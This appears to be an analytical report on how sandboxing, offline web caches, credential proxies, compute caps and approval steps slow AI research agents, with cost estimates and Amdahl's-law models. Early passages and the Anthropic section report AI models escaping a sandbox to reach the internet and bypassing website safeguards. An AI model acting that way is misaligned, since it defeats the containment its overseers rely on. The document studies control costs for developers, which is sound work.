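On September 20, a research model gained limited access to the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and strengthened the isolation. Reinforcement learning and internal inference on frontier models resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. However, Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic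 AI system gains internet access* that the company decided to abandon training of the model involved. This is a further one-off loss, whose size depends on how much compute the run had already used and how much of the work can help later models.

The two pauses lasted a total of 25 days, about a third of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1. They covered only part of OpenAI's research, so the company lost less than a third of its output. Over a full year with no other pauses, 25 days would be 6.8% of the time.

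### Building isolation late and working inside it

The "great cost and delays" that OpenAI acknowledged came from stopping work, rebuilding environments, moving workloads and other steps to meet the new standards. To estimate how much slower research is in the new environments, OpenAI would have to compare the same kind of work before July 20 and some time after migration, while accounting for better models and more compute.

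Some of the costs came from the July incident and would have arisen even if OpenAI had never changed its sandboxes. Fortune reports that outside experts estimate the company used between $4 million and $15 million of compute to investigate the attack. Counting that as a cost of isolation would overstate the cost of sandboxes.

OpenAI could also have avoided some of the delay by starting work on the new environment earlier. In the illustrative queue, the average workload is paused for ten days because the developer no longer accepts the risk of running it in the old environment. A developer that started before the risk became urgent could build the new environment while the old one was still running. If each workload then had to stop for only half a day during the switch, starting earlier would save an average of 9.5 days per workload.

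Starting early also prolongs the recurring slowdown. At the illustrative 5%, an extra year in the sandbox loses about 18 days of work, more than the 14-day stop it might avoid. If early isolation does avoid the stop, it saves research time over that year only when the slowdown is below 3.8%. This comparison leaves out the harm an incident could cause, which would often be the main reason to build the sandbox early.

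OpenAI has reserved "substantial compute" for continuous red-teaming (attacks on its own systems to find weaknesses), according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Red-teaming is also now part of the safety cases, the structured arguments that the company uses to decide whether training and evaluation can proceed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* specifies that the company's strongest models do this testing, so red-teaming competes with research for some of the same capacity. Monitoring takes additional compute.

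This loss of usefulness is likely to last. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* named sandboxed environments as the way to contain models during research. Stricter isolation would reduce usefulness further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by UNN, warned that separating AI data centres from the internet would essentially require research groups to work inside them. He called this "a huge overhead" and doubted that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone.

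### A system with isolation from the start

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system that used sandboxes from the beginning. An independent researcher built it for one operator with a laptop and a cloud account. In its main mode, AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to improve a solution that a program can score. Each agent works for up to about an hour in a fresh sandbox, where it writes and runs its own code and keeps a lab notebook.

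The sandbox has no network access by default and contains no credentials. The agent cannot change the core system files, and large datasets are read-only. For machine-learning tasks, the sandbox provides one H100 graphics processor. A default limit of $4 on model use can end the run at any turn, so the agent has to keep its current solution saved. A separate control program, which the agent cannot modify, records its tool calls and scores its solutions in another sandbox.

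The system worked on fourteen problems over six days in October, using about $180 of model time. It improved on the published results for four open problems in quantum information. One result was a circuit for preparing a state used in quantum error correction. It had 44 gates, as many as the best published circuit, but needed six layers of operations instead of eight. Another result reduced the terms needed to write a certain quantum state from twelve to ten. In a separate campaign, agents redesigned part of a chip and cut its energy use per operation by 77.7% in simulation.

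The task closest to AI research went less well. Agents tried to design a language model with at most 20 million parameters that would match the much larger GPT-2. They had closed 24% of the gap between their starting model and GPT-2 when the session reached the cloud account's spending limit and ended. More money might have helped, but there is no evidence in the record that isolation was the obstacle.

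Of the 104 recorded runs on the fourteen problems, only 39 beat the score of the solution they started from, and in eight of those at least part of the gain came from faulty scoring. Another 58 matched the starting score, including at least ten that returned the original solution essentially unchanged. Five produced no valid solution because they reached a limit on spending or steps. Three more runs crashed before scoring and are not in the total. Limits and crashes thus account for eight of 107 runs, about 7%, while over half ended without a gain for other reasons.

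Making such a system reliable also involves dealing with smaller faults. A checking sandbox with a fixed 2 GB memory limit stopped a valid evaluation. One session found a promising result but ran out of memory on the host machine before saving it, and Ganesan afterwards told agents to save continuously. In the chip task, the control program repeated a full evaluation of 10 to 12 minutes whenever an agent started from an existing design. Storing the evaluation's output removed the repetition, an example of how a few hours of engineering can sometimes remove a recurring delay.

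The agents worked in separate sandboxes but could build on each other's results through a shared archive. Each received an earlier solution and a summary of scores. In the chip campaign, one agent combined the clock design of its starting solution with arithmetic from a parallel run, which reduced energy use from 274.9 to 252.8 femtojoules per operation. On another problem, two agents independently implemented the same search method, which their notes had listed as untried. Direct communication might have prevented the duplication, but the two attempts together produced a better result than the earlier methods.

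The operator did much of the work that made isolation practical. Before the agents started, he chose each problem, checked the literature, and wrote the scoring program, starting solution and notes. After each session, he added a table of what the agents had already measured, which was the main way agents learned from earlier sessions. An agent in a sandbox may appear to need little from outside because a person has already supplied what it needs. In three later runs, agents worked without this help and had network access only while choosing and auditing the problem. All three runs tied existing records.

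These problems also suited a sandbox unusually well because a program could check most of the answers and an hour was long enough for a useful attempt. In open-ended research, nobody can list in advance everything the agent will need, because the agent has not yet decided which experiments to run.

Ganesan did not measure how much the isolation limited the agents' progress. The paper has no repeated runs from the same starting conditions, no tests that remove one part of the system at a time, and no comparisons at equal compute. The results show that agents can make advances on some problems inside strict sandboxes, but the agents might have made more advances, or made them sooner, with fewer restrictions.

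A direct test would give agents the same problems, model and budget in two environments, one strict and one more open, and compare how often they improve on the starting solution. Agents in the *Infinity Machine* campaigns improved on it in 37.5% of recorded runs. A trial would need about 620 runs in each environment to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. The model time would cost about $2,000 at the campaigns' average of $1.64 per run. The same number of six-day research projects, each with a model budget of $3,000, would cost up to $3.7 million.

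## Restricting internet, data and cluster access

An agent in a sandbox still needs papers, software, data and computing time from outside, and a developer can allow or deny access to each separately. The usefulness lost to a restriction depends on which research steps need the restricted resource and how good a substitute the developer can offer.

| Affordance | Research steps that use it | Possible substitute | What the substitute leaves out |
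|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Reading papers, finding methods, checking whether an idea is new | A cached web | Very recent work, pages nobody saved, sites that respond to the visitor |
| Software packages | Setting up experiments, running other people's methods | An internal mirror | New releases, code its authors host elsewhere |
| Outside services | Grading outputs, comparing models, recruiting participants | In-house versions | Other companies' closed models, human participants |
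| Internal code and data | Extending earlier work, explaining past results | A read-only copy or a sample | Rare cases, reasons nobody wrote down |
| Credentials | Logging in to any of the above | A separate program that makes approved requests | Requests nobody foresaw |
| Cluster jobs | Training models, repeating experiments, testing at scale | Smaller runs, or a person who submits the job | The result of the large run, if nobody approves it |

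### OpenAI's offline web

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models on indexed and cached web content, without live internet access. The models can still use browsers and applications, but only on stored material. According to Campbell, OpenAI says live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". It will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not specified the safeguards.

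The claim is easier to accept for training than for research. According to the company statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, models "can still learn to browse, search, and use applications" on the offline web. A model learning to browse needs realistic pages, but it rarely matters which ones, while a research agent often needs one particular page. A stored copy even has an advantage for training, because it stays the same between attempts at a task.

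Suppose a cache holds 95% of the pages an agent looks for, and a project needs 20 of them. The chance that the cache has all 20 is only 36%. If the agent can find an equally good page for four out of five missing ones, effective coverage rises to 99% and the chance to 82%. Gaps in the cache will seldom matter for textbook methods, which appear on many pages, but they matter more for an unusual dataset, which may be described on only one.

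Caches also go out of date. If a team refreshes its cache once a month, a new paper is missing for about 15 days on average. This delay matters little for a survey of ten years of work, but it could matter a lot when an agent is checking whether someone has just published the same idea.

Search Engine Roundtable describes a setting for some ChatGPT workspaces that uses OpenAI's stored web content instead of searching the live web. A developer could give research agents a similar cached search and allow live access only for pages missing from the cache.

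Training on a cached web might also make models worse at using the live one. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared web research agents with 7 billion parameters and found that those trained on static or simulated web data consistently did worse than those trained on the live web. The agents also differed in many other ways, so the comparison did not isolate the cause. If the effect is real, it could make the next generation of research agents less useful, though it would not slow today's research.

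### Disconnecting the whole data centre

OpenAI's infrastructure still has some outside connections, including ones for monitoring and testing, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

Steven Adler warned about the overhead of air-gapping, which *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* describes as physically separating data centres from the internet. Giving models an offline web avoids most of this overhead, since researchers can still connect from their usual offices.

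Air-gapping would slow people as well as agents, so the slowdown could outweigh the whole benefit of AI. Suppose that working in a disconnected data centre makes a research programme 20% slower. If AI would speed the programme up by a factor of 3 without the restriction, the restricted speedup is 2.4 and retained speedup is 0.70. If AI would speed it up by a factor of only 1.2, the restricted speedup is 0.96 and retained speedup is −0.2. In that second case, the company would do better to keep its old data centre and not use AI.

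Adler's doubt was about a company that disconnected its data centres unilaterally. If its competitors did the same, the company would lose just as much research but would not fall behind them. A shared rule could therefore address the part of his objection that concerns competition.

### Anthropic's evaluations

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic extended an earlier restriction on live internet access to cover all its internal evaluations, after finding that its models had used some real websites in unintended ways. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others.

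Moving an evaluation offline keeps the task but may change what it measures, so the company may have to retest older models before it can compare them with new ones. If the company discontinues the evaluation instead, the task is lost, and if no other evaluation tests the same ability, researchers can't measure that ability in new models until they build a replacement.

Anthropic also built tools that detect and block unsafe web use. In a test, they blocked all the reported cases. The tools could eventually let agents use the live web again, but the test did not measure how often they would block harmless requests.

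Neither company reported how much its decision hinders agents doing everyday research. OpenAI's decision applies to models in training, and Anthropic's applies to models under evaluation. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one of the incidents happened while an Anthropic researcher was using a model for internal work, so at least some everyday use involved the live web. That use may change too, because Anthropic plans to move internal agents to central infrastructure with strong isolation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

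### Separating lookup from finding the answer

Benchmarks that compare agents with and without web access offer some evidence of how much access helps, but the answers may already be online, which is mostly not a problem in everyday research. Looking up a useful theorem is honest research, but an agent that finds the finished solution has shown only that someone else solved the problem.

*PACE* (2026), a study of an agent that writes mathematical proofs, shows how much the kind of access matters. It compared three kinds on problems with known proofs, keeping the agent, settings and scoring the same. One was a frozen web, which excluded versions of documents released after a cutoff date but included abstracts that described earlier results.

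| Access | Proof score | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|
| No web | 70.28 | 35.29% |
| Frozen web | 75.16 | 39.22% |
| Live web | 80.82 | 56.86% |

These percentages match 18, 20 and 29 complete proofs on 51 problems. If those are the counts, the frozen web added only two proofs, which could easily be chance, and the live web added another nine. Some of the nine may have come from newer background material and some from finding the proof itself online.

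A developer's estimate of how much usefulness is lost by replacing the live web with a frozen one depends heavily on whether those nine are counted as honest. The frozen web preserved 18% of the live web's gain in complete proofs if all of them were honest, and the whole honest gain if none were. By proof score, which gives partial credit, the lower figure is 46%.

Researchers can reduce this problem by blocking known answers. In its tests of web agents, *Web$hell* (2026) excluded Hugging Face pages that contained reference answers. It also ran the experiments for each benchmark concurrently, because live search results change over time. A team that tested unrestricted agents one month and restricted agents the next could mistake such a change for an effect of the restriction.

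*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, has one of the more careful designs. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each attempted 26 tasks eight times without web access and eight times with search and page fetching over a web snapshot from October 1, 2026, for a total of 2,080 attempts. The budgets were identical, and the notes an agent kept on its web results counted towards its costs, as they would for a research agent.

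A comparison can also underestimate what the web could contribute, because an agent with web access may not use it. In a follow-up, *OWE-Bench* told two of the models to research earlier work on five tasks before writing any code. A matched group without web access got the same instruction but could draw only on existing knowledge and what was already in its environment. This separates the value of the web from the value of thinking about prior work first.

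Even a test of this size would miss small effects. Assuming that each attempt either succeeds or fails, that about half succeed, and that all are independent, the design would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points across all five models. For a single model, the difference would have to be about 14 points. The test also compares a cached web only with no web. A developer considering replacing live access with a cache would need a third group with the live web, and some way to keep that group from finding the answers online.

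A developer might instead give agents partial access, letting them search but not open pages, since a list of search results is easier to control. *SearchGym* (2026) tested this limit on a small model and reported a relative drop of about 19% on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants. Research would probably suffer more, because a short extract from a paper rarely contains enough detail to reproduce its method.

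### A test on alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured the effect of web access on AI research. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 one alignment failure at a time, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and asked them to find training methods that reduced it in a small open model.

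Before each run, four agents based on a weaker model searched the web and wrote a shared survey of existing methods. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They could search the web, read one another's results in a forum, and train the model for about 30 minutes per method on one high-end graphics processor (an H200). A separate evaluator scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

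For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with parts of this arrangement removed. The table gives the best score among the first 150 methods in each run.

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Web, survey and forum | 23.3% |
| Survey and forum, no web | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |
| Web and survey, no forum | 17.1% |

The best result came from a run without web access, but this does not show that web access hurt the agents' performance. Each condition had only one run, and the researchers found that repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions. The results are consistent with web access having either no value or a fair amount of value during the search.

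More runs would help, but they would be expensive. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, a study would need about 63 runs with web access and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. Chen and colleagues put the model cost at roughly $4 per agent-hour, so a full run with five agents costs $960, and the whole study would cost about $121,000, not including processors.

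The survey also came from the web. The agents with a survey but no web access relied on reading that other agents had already done, so the comparison supports preparing a good collection of literature more than it supports doing without one. Sycophancy suits a survey written in advance because researchers have already studied it extensively. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% relied on the same basic technique, which follows a well-known earlier paper. An advance survey would be less complete for a question whose relevant literature only becomes clear halfway through the project.

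The no-web condition removed search and paper retrieval, so it provides little evidence about what agents would lose if they could not download software or datasets.

### Software packages and outside services

A mirror is an internal copy of a public package store. The agent loses nothing by using one as long as it has the packages the agent needs. The mirror is most likely to lack new software, because a developer may keep each release off the mirror for a while in case someone finds malicious code in it.

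Suppose an experiment uses 200 packages and the mirror holds back new releases for a week. If the experiment calls for four of the withheld releases, and older versions would work for three of them, the fourth still blocks it. This would happen often to an agent reproducing a method published yesterday, but hardly ever to one doing ordinary fine-tuning.

A missing library can hurt results much more if it rules out a whole kind of method. In further runs on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted which training methods the agents could use, though not which packages. With any method allowed, the best one closed 26.4% of the gap. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the best result was 6.0% with public datasets and 4.5% with data the agents made themselves. Allowing one more technique, which trains the model to match the output probabilities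 of a frozen copy of itself, raised the result to 18.7%.

These were also single runs, but the gap between 4.5% and 26.4% is far larger than any in the web comparison. A package list that omitted the library for that extra technique could have removed most of the agents' gain. Counting experiments would not have revealed the loss, because the run that finished last had also proposed the most methods.

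Limiting an agent's methods may not always reduce its usefulness so much. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and let it change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. The test didn't include an agent free to choose its own training methods, so we don't know how much better such an agent would have done.

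Outside services are harder to replicate internally than packages. A company can run its own experiment tracker or store its own datasets, but it cannot host a competitor's closed model, and an agent that needs human participants still needs a way to reach them. A proxy that allows only approved requests to approved services can preserve much of this access.

Replacing a service that grades results needs special care. Some benchmarks relied on their own specially trained grading model. Chen and colleagues used a stronger model through an API instead, after checking that it reproduced the original grades. A developer that cut off outside models would have to replace API graders with models it runs itself, and check them in the same way. If the grader changes in the middle of a project, researchers have to regrade the earlier outputs before they can compare earlier and later scores. An agent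 that overlooked this might report an improvement that came entirely from a more generous grader.

### Internal code, data and credentials

A research agent uses its company's code to extend earlier work, and the company's data and logs to explain past results. A read-only copy of the code is usually enough, because the agent can edit its own version and ask a person to merge the changes. If nobody wrote down the reason for a past change, the agent cannot recover it, and removing the restrictions would help only if the agent could then ask the engineer who made the change.

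Data samples are a worse substitute when the agent is looking for something rare. Suppose a fault affects one in 10,000 of the company's 10 million training records. The full dataset contains about 1,000 examples of the fault. A random sample of 10,000 records contains one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. An agent could use this sample to measure common properties of the data quite accurately and never discover the fault.

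Some data restrictions improve research. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study knew which benchmarks they had to improve, but the evaluator showed them only scores, never the test examples. This kept the agents from fitting their methods to the test, and they still made progress on all ten failures. The restriction also makes it harder to understand why a method failed, since a researcher would normally read the examples it failed on. A developer can reduce this problem by giving agents a separate set of examples for diagnosis.

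The developer can keep credentials in a separate program that makes approved requests on the agent's behalf. This barely reduces the agent's usefulness when requests are predictable, such as reading a dataset or saving a trained model. It works less well for debugging. If a login fails because of a wrong setting, an agent that cannot see the setting may spend hours looking for the fault in its own code.

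Developers also issue credentials that expire. Suppose an agent starts a ten-hour job at 5 p.m. with a credential that lasts eight hours. The job finishes at 3 a.m. but cannot save its results until someone renews the credential at 9 a.m., so the project loses six hours. If the job instead stops with an error and discards its results, the project also loses the ten hours of computing. Automatic renewal for approved jobs would avoid both losses.

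### Caps on cluster jobs

A developer can cap the size of each job, the total compute an agent uses, or the number of jobs it runs at once. Each cap affects different research steps.

Suppose a project consists of 40 independent small experiments, which each need one processor for eight hours, and a final test on a much larger model, which needs 64 processors for 50 hours. The small experiments use 320 processor-hours in total, and the final test uses 3,200.

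| Cap | Time for the 40 small experiments | Time for the large test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 50 hours |
| 8 processors per job | 8 hours | At least 400 hours, if the model fits |
| 1,000 processor-hours in total | 8 hours | Impossible |
| 4 jobs at once | 80 hours | 50 hours |

The cap on total compute lets the 40 small experiments run on schedule but blocks the 41st planned job, the only one that could show whether the result holds at scale. A developer that counted jobs would report that the cap affected 2% of the work, which understates the loss.

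A compute cap can change a project's conclusion. Suppose method A has an error rate of 20% at the cap and method B has 22%. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces A's error rate by a tenth and B's by a fifth. With ten times the compute, the rates are 18.0% and 17.6%. With a hundred times, they are 16.2% and 14.1%. An agent that compared the methods only at the cap would recommend A, even though B is better at both larger scales.

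Experiments at several small sizes can partly replace the large test. At a tenth of the capped size, A's error rate would be 22.2% and B's 27.5%, so the agent could see that B improves faster and predict that it will overtake A. The prediction is reliable only if the trend continues. Small experiments also cannot reveal problems that appear only in large runs, such as unstable training or a communication fault between 64 processors.

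The agent can still run the large test if a person submits the job on its behalf. Submitting one job is little work, and the person may notice a mistake before the experiment uses 3,200 processor-hours. Waiting an hour for that person would add only 0.7% to a six-day training run.

The same wait would slow research substantially when experiments are small. In Chen and colleagues' runs, five agents produced roughly 150 scored methods, or one per agent every 1.6 hours over a full 48 hours. If each agent had to wait an hour for someone to submit each job and had nothing else to do meanwhile, they would produce about 92 in the same time. A developer could let agents submit small jobs freely and require approval only above a certain size, but this would give agents some reason to prefer small experiments.

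### How much research fits within a fixed allowance

Chen and colleagues' agents achieved a good deal within their caps. For all ten alignment failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The method the researchers selected for further testing kept its gain on models up to 4.7 times the size. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes about 75 processor-hours.

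The agents' methods also outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures those researchers addressed. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Only the selected methods needed a test on a larger model, so a developer could cap the search tightly and have a person approve one larger run at the end. This works when the small experiments rank methods in roughly the right order, as they seem to have done here, but it would fail in the earlier illustration with methods A and B.

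Two longer runs give some idea of how much a cap on total compute would lower scores. In each, 12 agents with eight H100 processors apiece spent seven days trying to reduce ten failures at once in a much larger model, which had 32 billion parameters in one run and 72 billion in the other. The next table shows how much of its final score each run had reached at several points, calculated from the scores that Chen and colleagues reported. The compute column assumes that all 96 processors were busy the whole time.

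| Time from the start | Compute, in processor-hours | Share of final score, 32-billion model | Share of final score, 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 192 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 day | 2,304 | 79% | 52% |
| 3 days | 6,912 | 84% | 100% |
| 7 days | 16,128 | 100% | 100% |

A one-day cap would have preserved most of the gain in one run but only about half in the other. A three-day cap would have preserved all of the second run's gain and saved more than half its compute. Nobody could have known this in advance, which is a reason to let agents apply for more compute while they are still improving. The agents also did not know they might have to stop early, and might have tried quicker methods if they had.

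A lower score may also matter less than it appears to. For two failures in the main study, deception and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the text a model processes), Chen and colleagues used a separate audit to test methods from different places in the ranking. The middle-ranked method did about as well as the top-ranked one on deception and nearly as well on prompt injection. One of several possible explanations they give is that limiting training to 30 minutes on one processor restricted how far the agents could explore methods that generalise. If so, the limit itself made the search less useful.

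The researchers also chose work that fitted the allowance. Every target model in the main study had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and each benchmark had to finish within about 30 minutes. When a full benchmark took longer, they usually replaced it with a smaller sample. These choices are sensible for a study that needs to test hundreds of methods, but they mean it began with questions a small allowance could answer. Chen and colleagues caution that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a fix could require many long runs. If each test took two days on one processor, the 75 processor-hours that covered 150 methods would cover only one full test.

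## From slower agents to slower research programmes

If restrictions halve the speed of a research agent, the programme usually slows by less than half, because people still do part of the work. The loss depends on the share of the research that agents do, and on whether a restriction slows their tasks or takes tasks away from them.

### Amdahl's law for research

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the total gain from speeding up one part of a job. For research, let a be the share of the work that agents do, counted in the time people would need for it, and let s be how many times faster than people the agents do it. If the programme takes one unit of time without AI, people still need 1 − a for their part and agents need a/s for theirs. The total speedup is therefore

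1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose agents do 60% of the work at ten times human speed. The programme takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original time, a speedup of 2.17. If control measures halve the agents' speed to five times human speed, the programme takes 0.52 of its original time, a speedup of 1.92. It keeps 0.92 / 1.17 of its gain, or 79%.

If the agents still work at ten times human speed but lose a third of their tasks, a falls to 0.4. The speedup drops to 1.56, and the programme keeps only 48% of its gain. People have to take back the lost tasks, and each then takes ten times as long as when an agent did it, whereas a slowed task takes only twice as long.

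When agents work at a speed of 10, halving their speed slows the programme as much as taking away one in nine of their tasks. Taking away a third of their tasks slows it as much as cutting their speed from 10 to 2.5. These equivalences hold however much of the work agents do, but the share of the gain that remains depends on how much they do, as the next table shows.

| Share of work agents do | Speedup without restrictions | Gain kept if agents work half as fast | Gain kept if agents lose a third of their tasks |
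|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 85% | 59% |
| 60% | 2.17 | 79% | 48% |
| 80% | 3.57 | 69% | 36% |
| 95% | 6.90 | 54% | 22% |

The same slowdown in agents delays a research programme more when agents do more of the work. When they do 60% of it, people account for most of the time the programme still takes, so slower agents add fairly little. When they do 95%, their work takes up about two thirds of that time, so slower agents delay the programme noticeably.

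Even a mild restriction removes more of a programme's gain as agents do more of the work. In the earlier example, blocking reviews made a 100-hour run 12.5% longer. With that slowdown, a programme would keep 97% of its gain if agents did 60% of the work, but 91% if they did 95%. A developer could not safely reuse this year's estimate of the loss next year, even with the same restrictions, because the agents' share of the work may have changed.

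Taking tasks away from agents usually delays a programme more than slowing the agents down, but there are exceptions because agents are faster at some tasks than others. If agents do a tenth of the programme's work at only 1.2 times human speed, giving that work back to people adds less than 2% of the original time, compared with 9.5% if the agents do it at 20 times human speed.

People may also be slower at the tasks returned to them than they used to be. OpenAI reports that attendance at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments declined in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. Traffic also fell in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. If a restriction then barred agents from troubleshooting, researchers would have less human help than they did before they had agents.

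### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law adds people's time to agents' time, as if each waited for the other to finish. If both can work in parallel, the programme takes only as long as the slower of the two. With agents doing 60% of the work, people need 0.4 of the original time and agents need 0.06, so halving the agents' speed doesn't slow the programme. With agents doing 95%, people need 0.05 and agents need 0.095, so the agents are the slower side and halving their speed leaves 45% of the gain. Real programmes fall somewhere between fully sequential and fully parallel work, since people can plan the next project while an agent runs the current one but can't interpret results until the agent has produced them.

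The formula also treats the time people spend on their part of the work as fixed, although restrictions can increase it. If approving and checking agents' work takes people an extra 2% of the programme's original time, the programme keeps 92% of its gain when agents do 60% of the work and 86% when they do 95%. These figures assume that someone is free to do the checking, which becomes less likely as each reviewer covers more agents.

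Quality does not appear in the formula at all. An agent that takes the same time but picks worse experiments has the same s.

The omission of compute is the hardest to fix, because a training run takes the same time whoever launches it. If a programme spends 30% of its time waiting for experiments on a cluster of fixed size, agents can speed up only the other 70%, so even extremely fast agents can speed up the programme by a factor of at most about 3.3. Slower agents therefore matter less in such a programme, but control measures that use up compute matter more because they also slow the experiments.

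*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. It also quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the share itself. If the share had risen from 0.1% to 10%, a monitor that uses 20% of the compute it covers would have gone from using 0.02% of research compute to using 2%, under the same monitoring rules.

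### Where OpenAI's compute went

When agents are slowed or blocked, a developer can use the freed compute for other work. OpenAI has published a rare measurement of this. In the week after the August 7 restrictions, Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their processors. Other models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed gained 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the processors, and that total processor use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models, and that anecdotal reports agree. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes from the same numbers that the safety restriction mostly moved compute elsewhere, even though the company wanted it to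 work.

Research can slow even when total compute use stays steady, because progress also depends on how the compute is allocated. The loss depends on how much more valuable the blocked work was than the work that replaced it. The next table applies invented values to OpenAI's percentages.

| Value of a processor-hour on Astra-class work, relative to other work | Fall in the value of research |
|---|---|
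| The same | 2% |
| Twice as much | 14% |
| Three times as much | 21% |

The loss for a given ratio could be higher than these figures, because researchers presumably ran their most promising experiments on the other models first. If the extra experiments on those models were worth only half as much as the earlier ones, the loss in the middle row would be 19%.

It could also be lower. In the weeks before, most of the Astra-class compute had gone to safety and security tests, so part of the fall may only reflect the end of those tests. The measurement covers one week and one kind of training. Its baseline is also a period when OpenAI had already paused or restricted much of its work, so it can't show what August would have looked like without restrictions.

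How easily a team can substitute another model will depend on what it is researching. A team comparing two ways to filter training data can probably use an older model and learn nearly as much, but a team studying how Astra behaves needs Astra itself.

### More experiments and more agent time

OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since it began tracking in January 2025. Astra's restrictions took effect that same month, so one might conclude that they had done little harm.

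But OpenAI's compute had grown significantly since 2025, as the company points out, so researchers could run more experiments even with the restrictions. Suppose they would have run twice as many as a year earlier without restrictions, and ran 1.5 times as many with them. August would still be a record, but the restrictions would have prevented a quarter of the experiments researchers could otherwise have run.

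Researchers who lost access to the strongest model might also have run several small tests instead of one large one, which would raise the count but perhaps teach them less. If a restriction stopped some researchers from running experiments at all, the average might leave them out because they would no longer count as active experimenters.

Agent working time has similar problems. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that this doesn't establish a threefold rise in productivity, since a researcher can run many agents at once and all their hours are counted. A restriction could even raise the figure. If an agent had to look for an approved method and so took eight hours over a five-hour job, the total would rise by three hours.

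Use is also very uneven. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices in August, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A limit on spending or on the number of simultaneous agents could therefore slow the projects that rely most on agents without affecting the typical researcher, and an average over all researchers would describe neither group well.

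### Why more activity yields less output

The best evidence of how far activity and output can diverge comes from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what each did next. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

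| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They also found that the number of new applications on four large software marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not.

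Amdahl's law can be used to estimate roughly how restrictions would affect releases. If we treat the 17.3 as the agents' speedup and the 1.3 as the total speedup, agents do about 24% of the work. Restrictions that halved the amount of code would then leave 92% of the gain in releases. A developer that judged its restrictions by lines of code would therefore greatly overestimate how much they slowed its releases.

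Unlike Amdahl's law, Demirer and colleagues' own model lets people partly compensate for a scarce input with a plentiful one. The data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, whereas Amdahl's law corresponds to zero, meaning no compensation is possible. With an elasticity of 0.25 in the illustration where agents do 60% of the work, halving their speed leaves 73% of the gain, compared with 79% under Amdahl's law. The loss is larger because the programme had come to rely more on whatever agents did fastest.

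Research may not follow the same pattern as software development. Demirer and colleagues used public repositories, could judge quality only indirectly, and caution that their figures may not apply to other fields. A failed experiment can also be useful in a way that an unreleased program usually is not.

Anthropic's figures show a similar narrowing, though with different baselines. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

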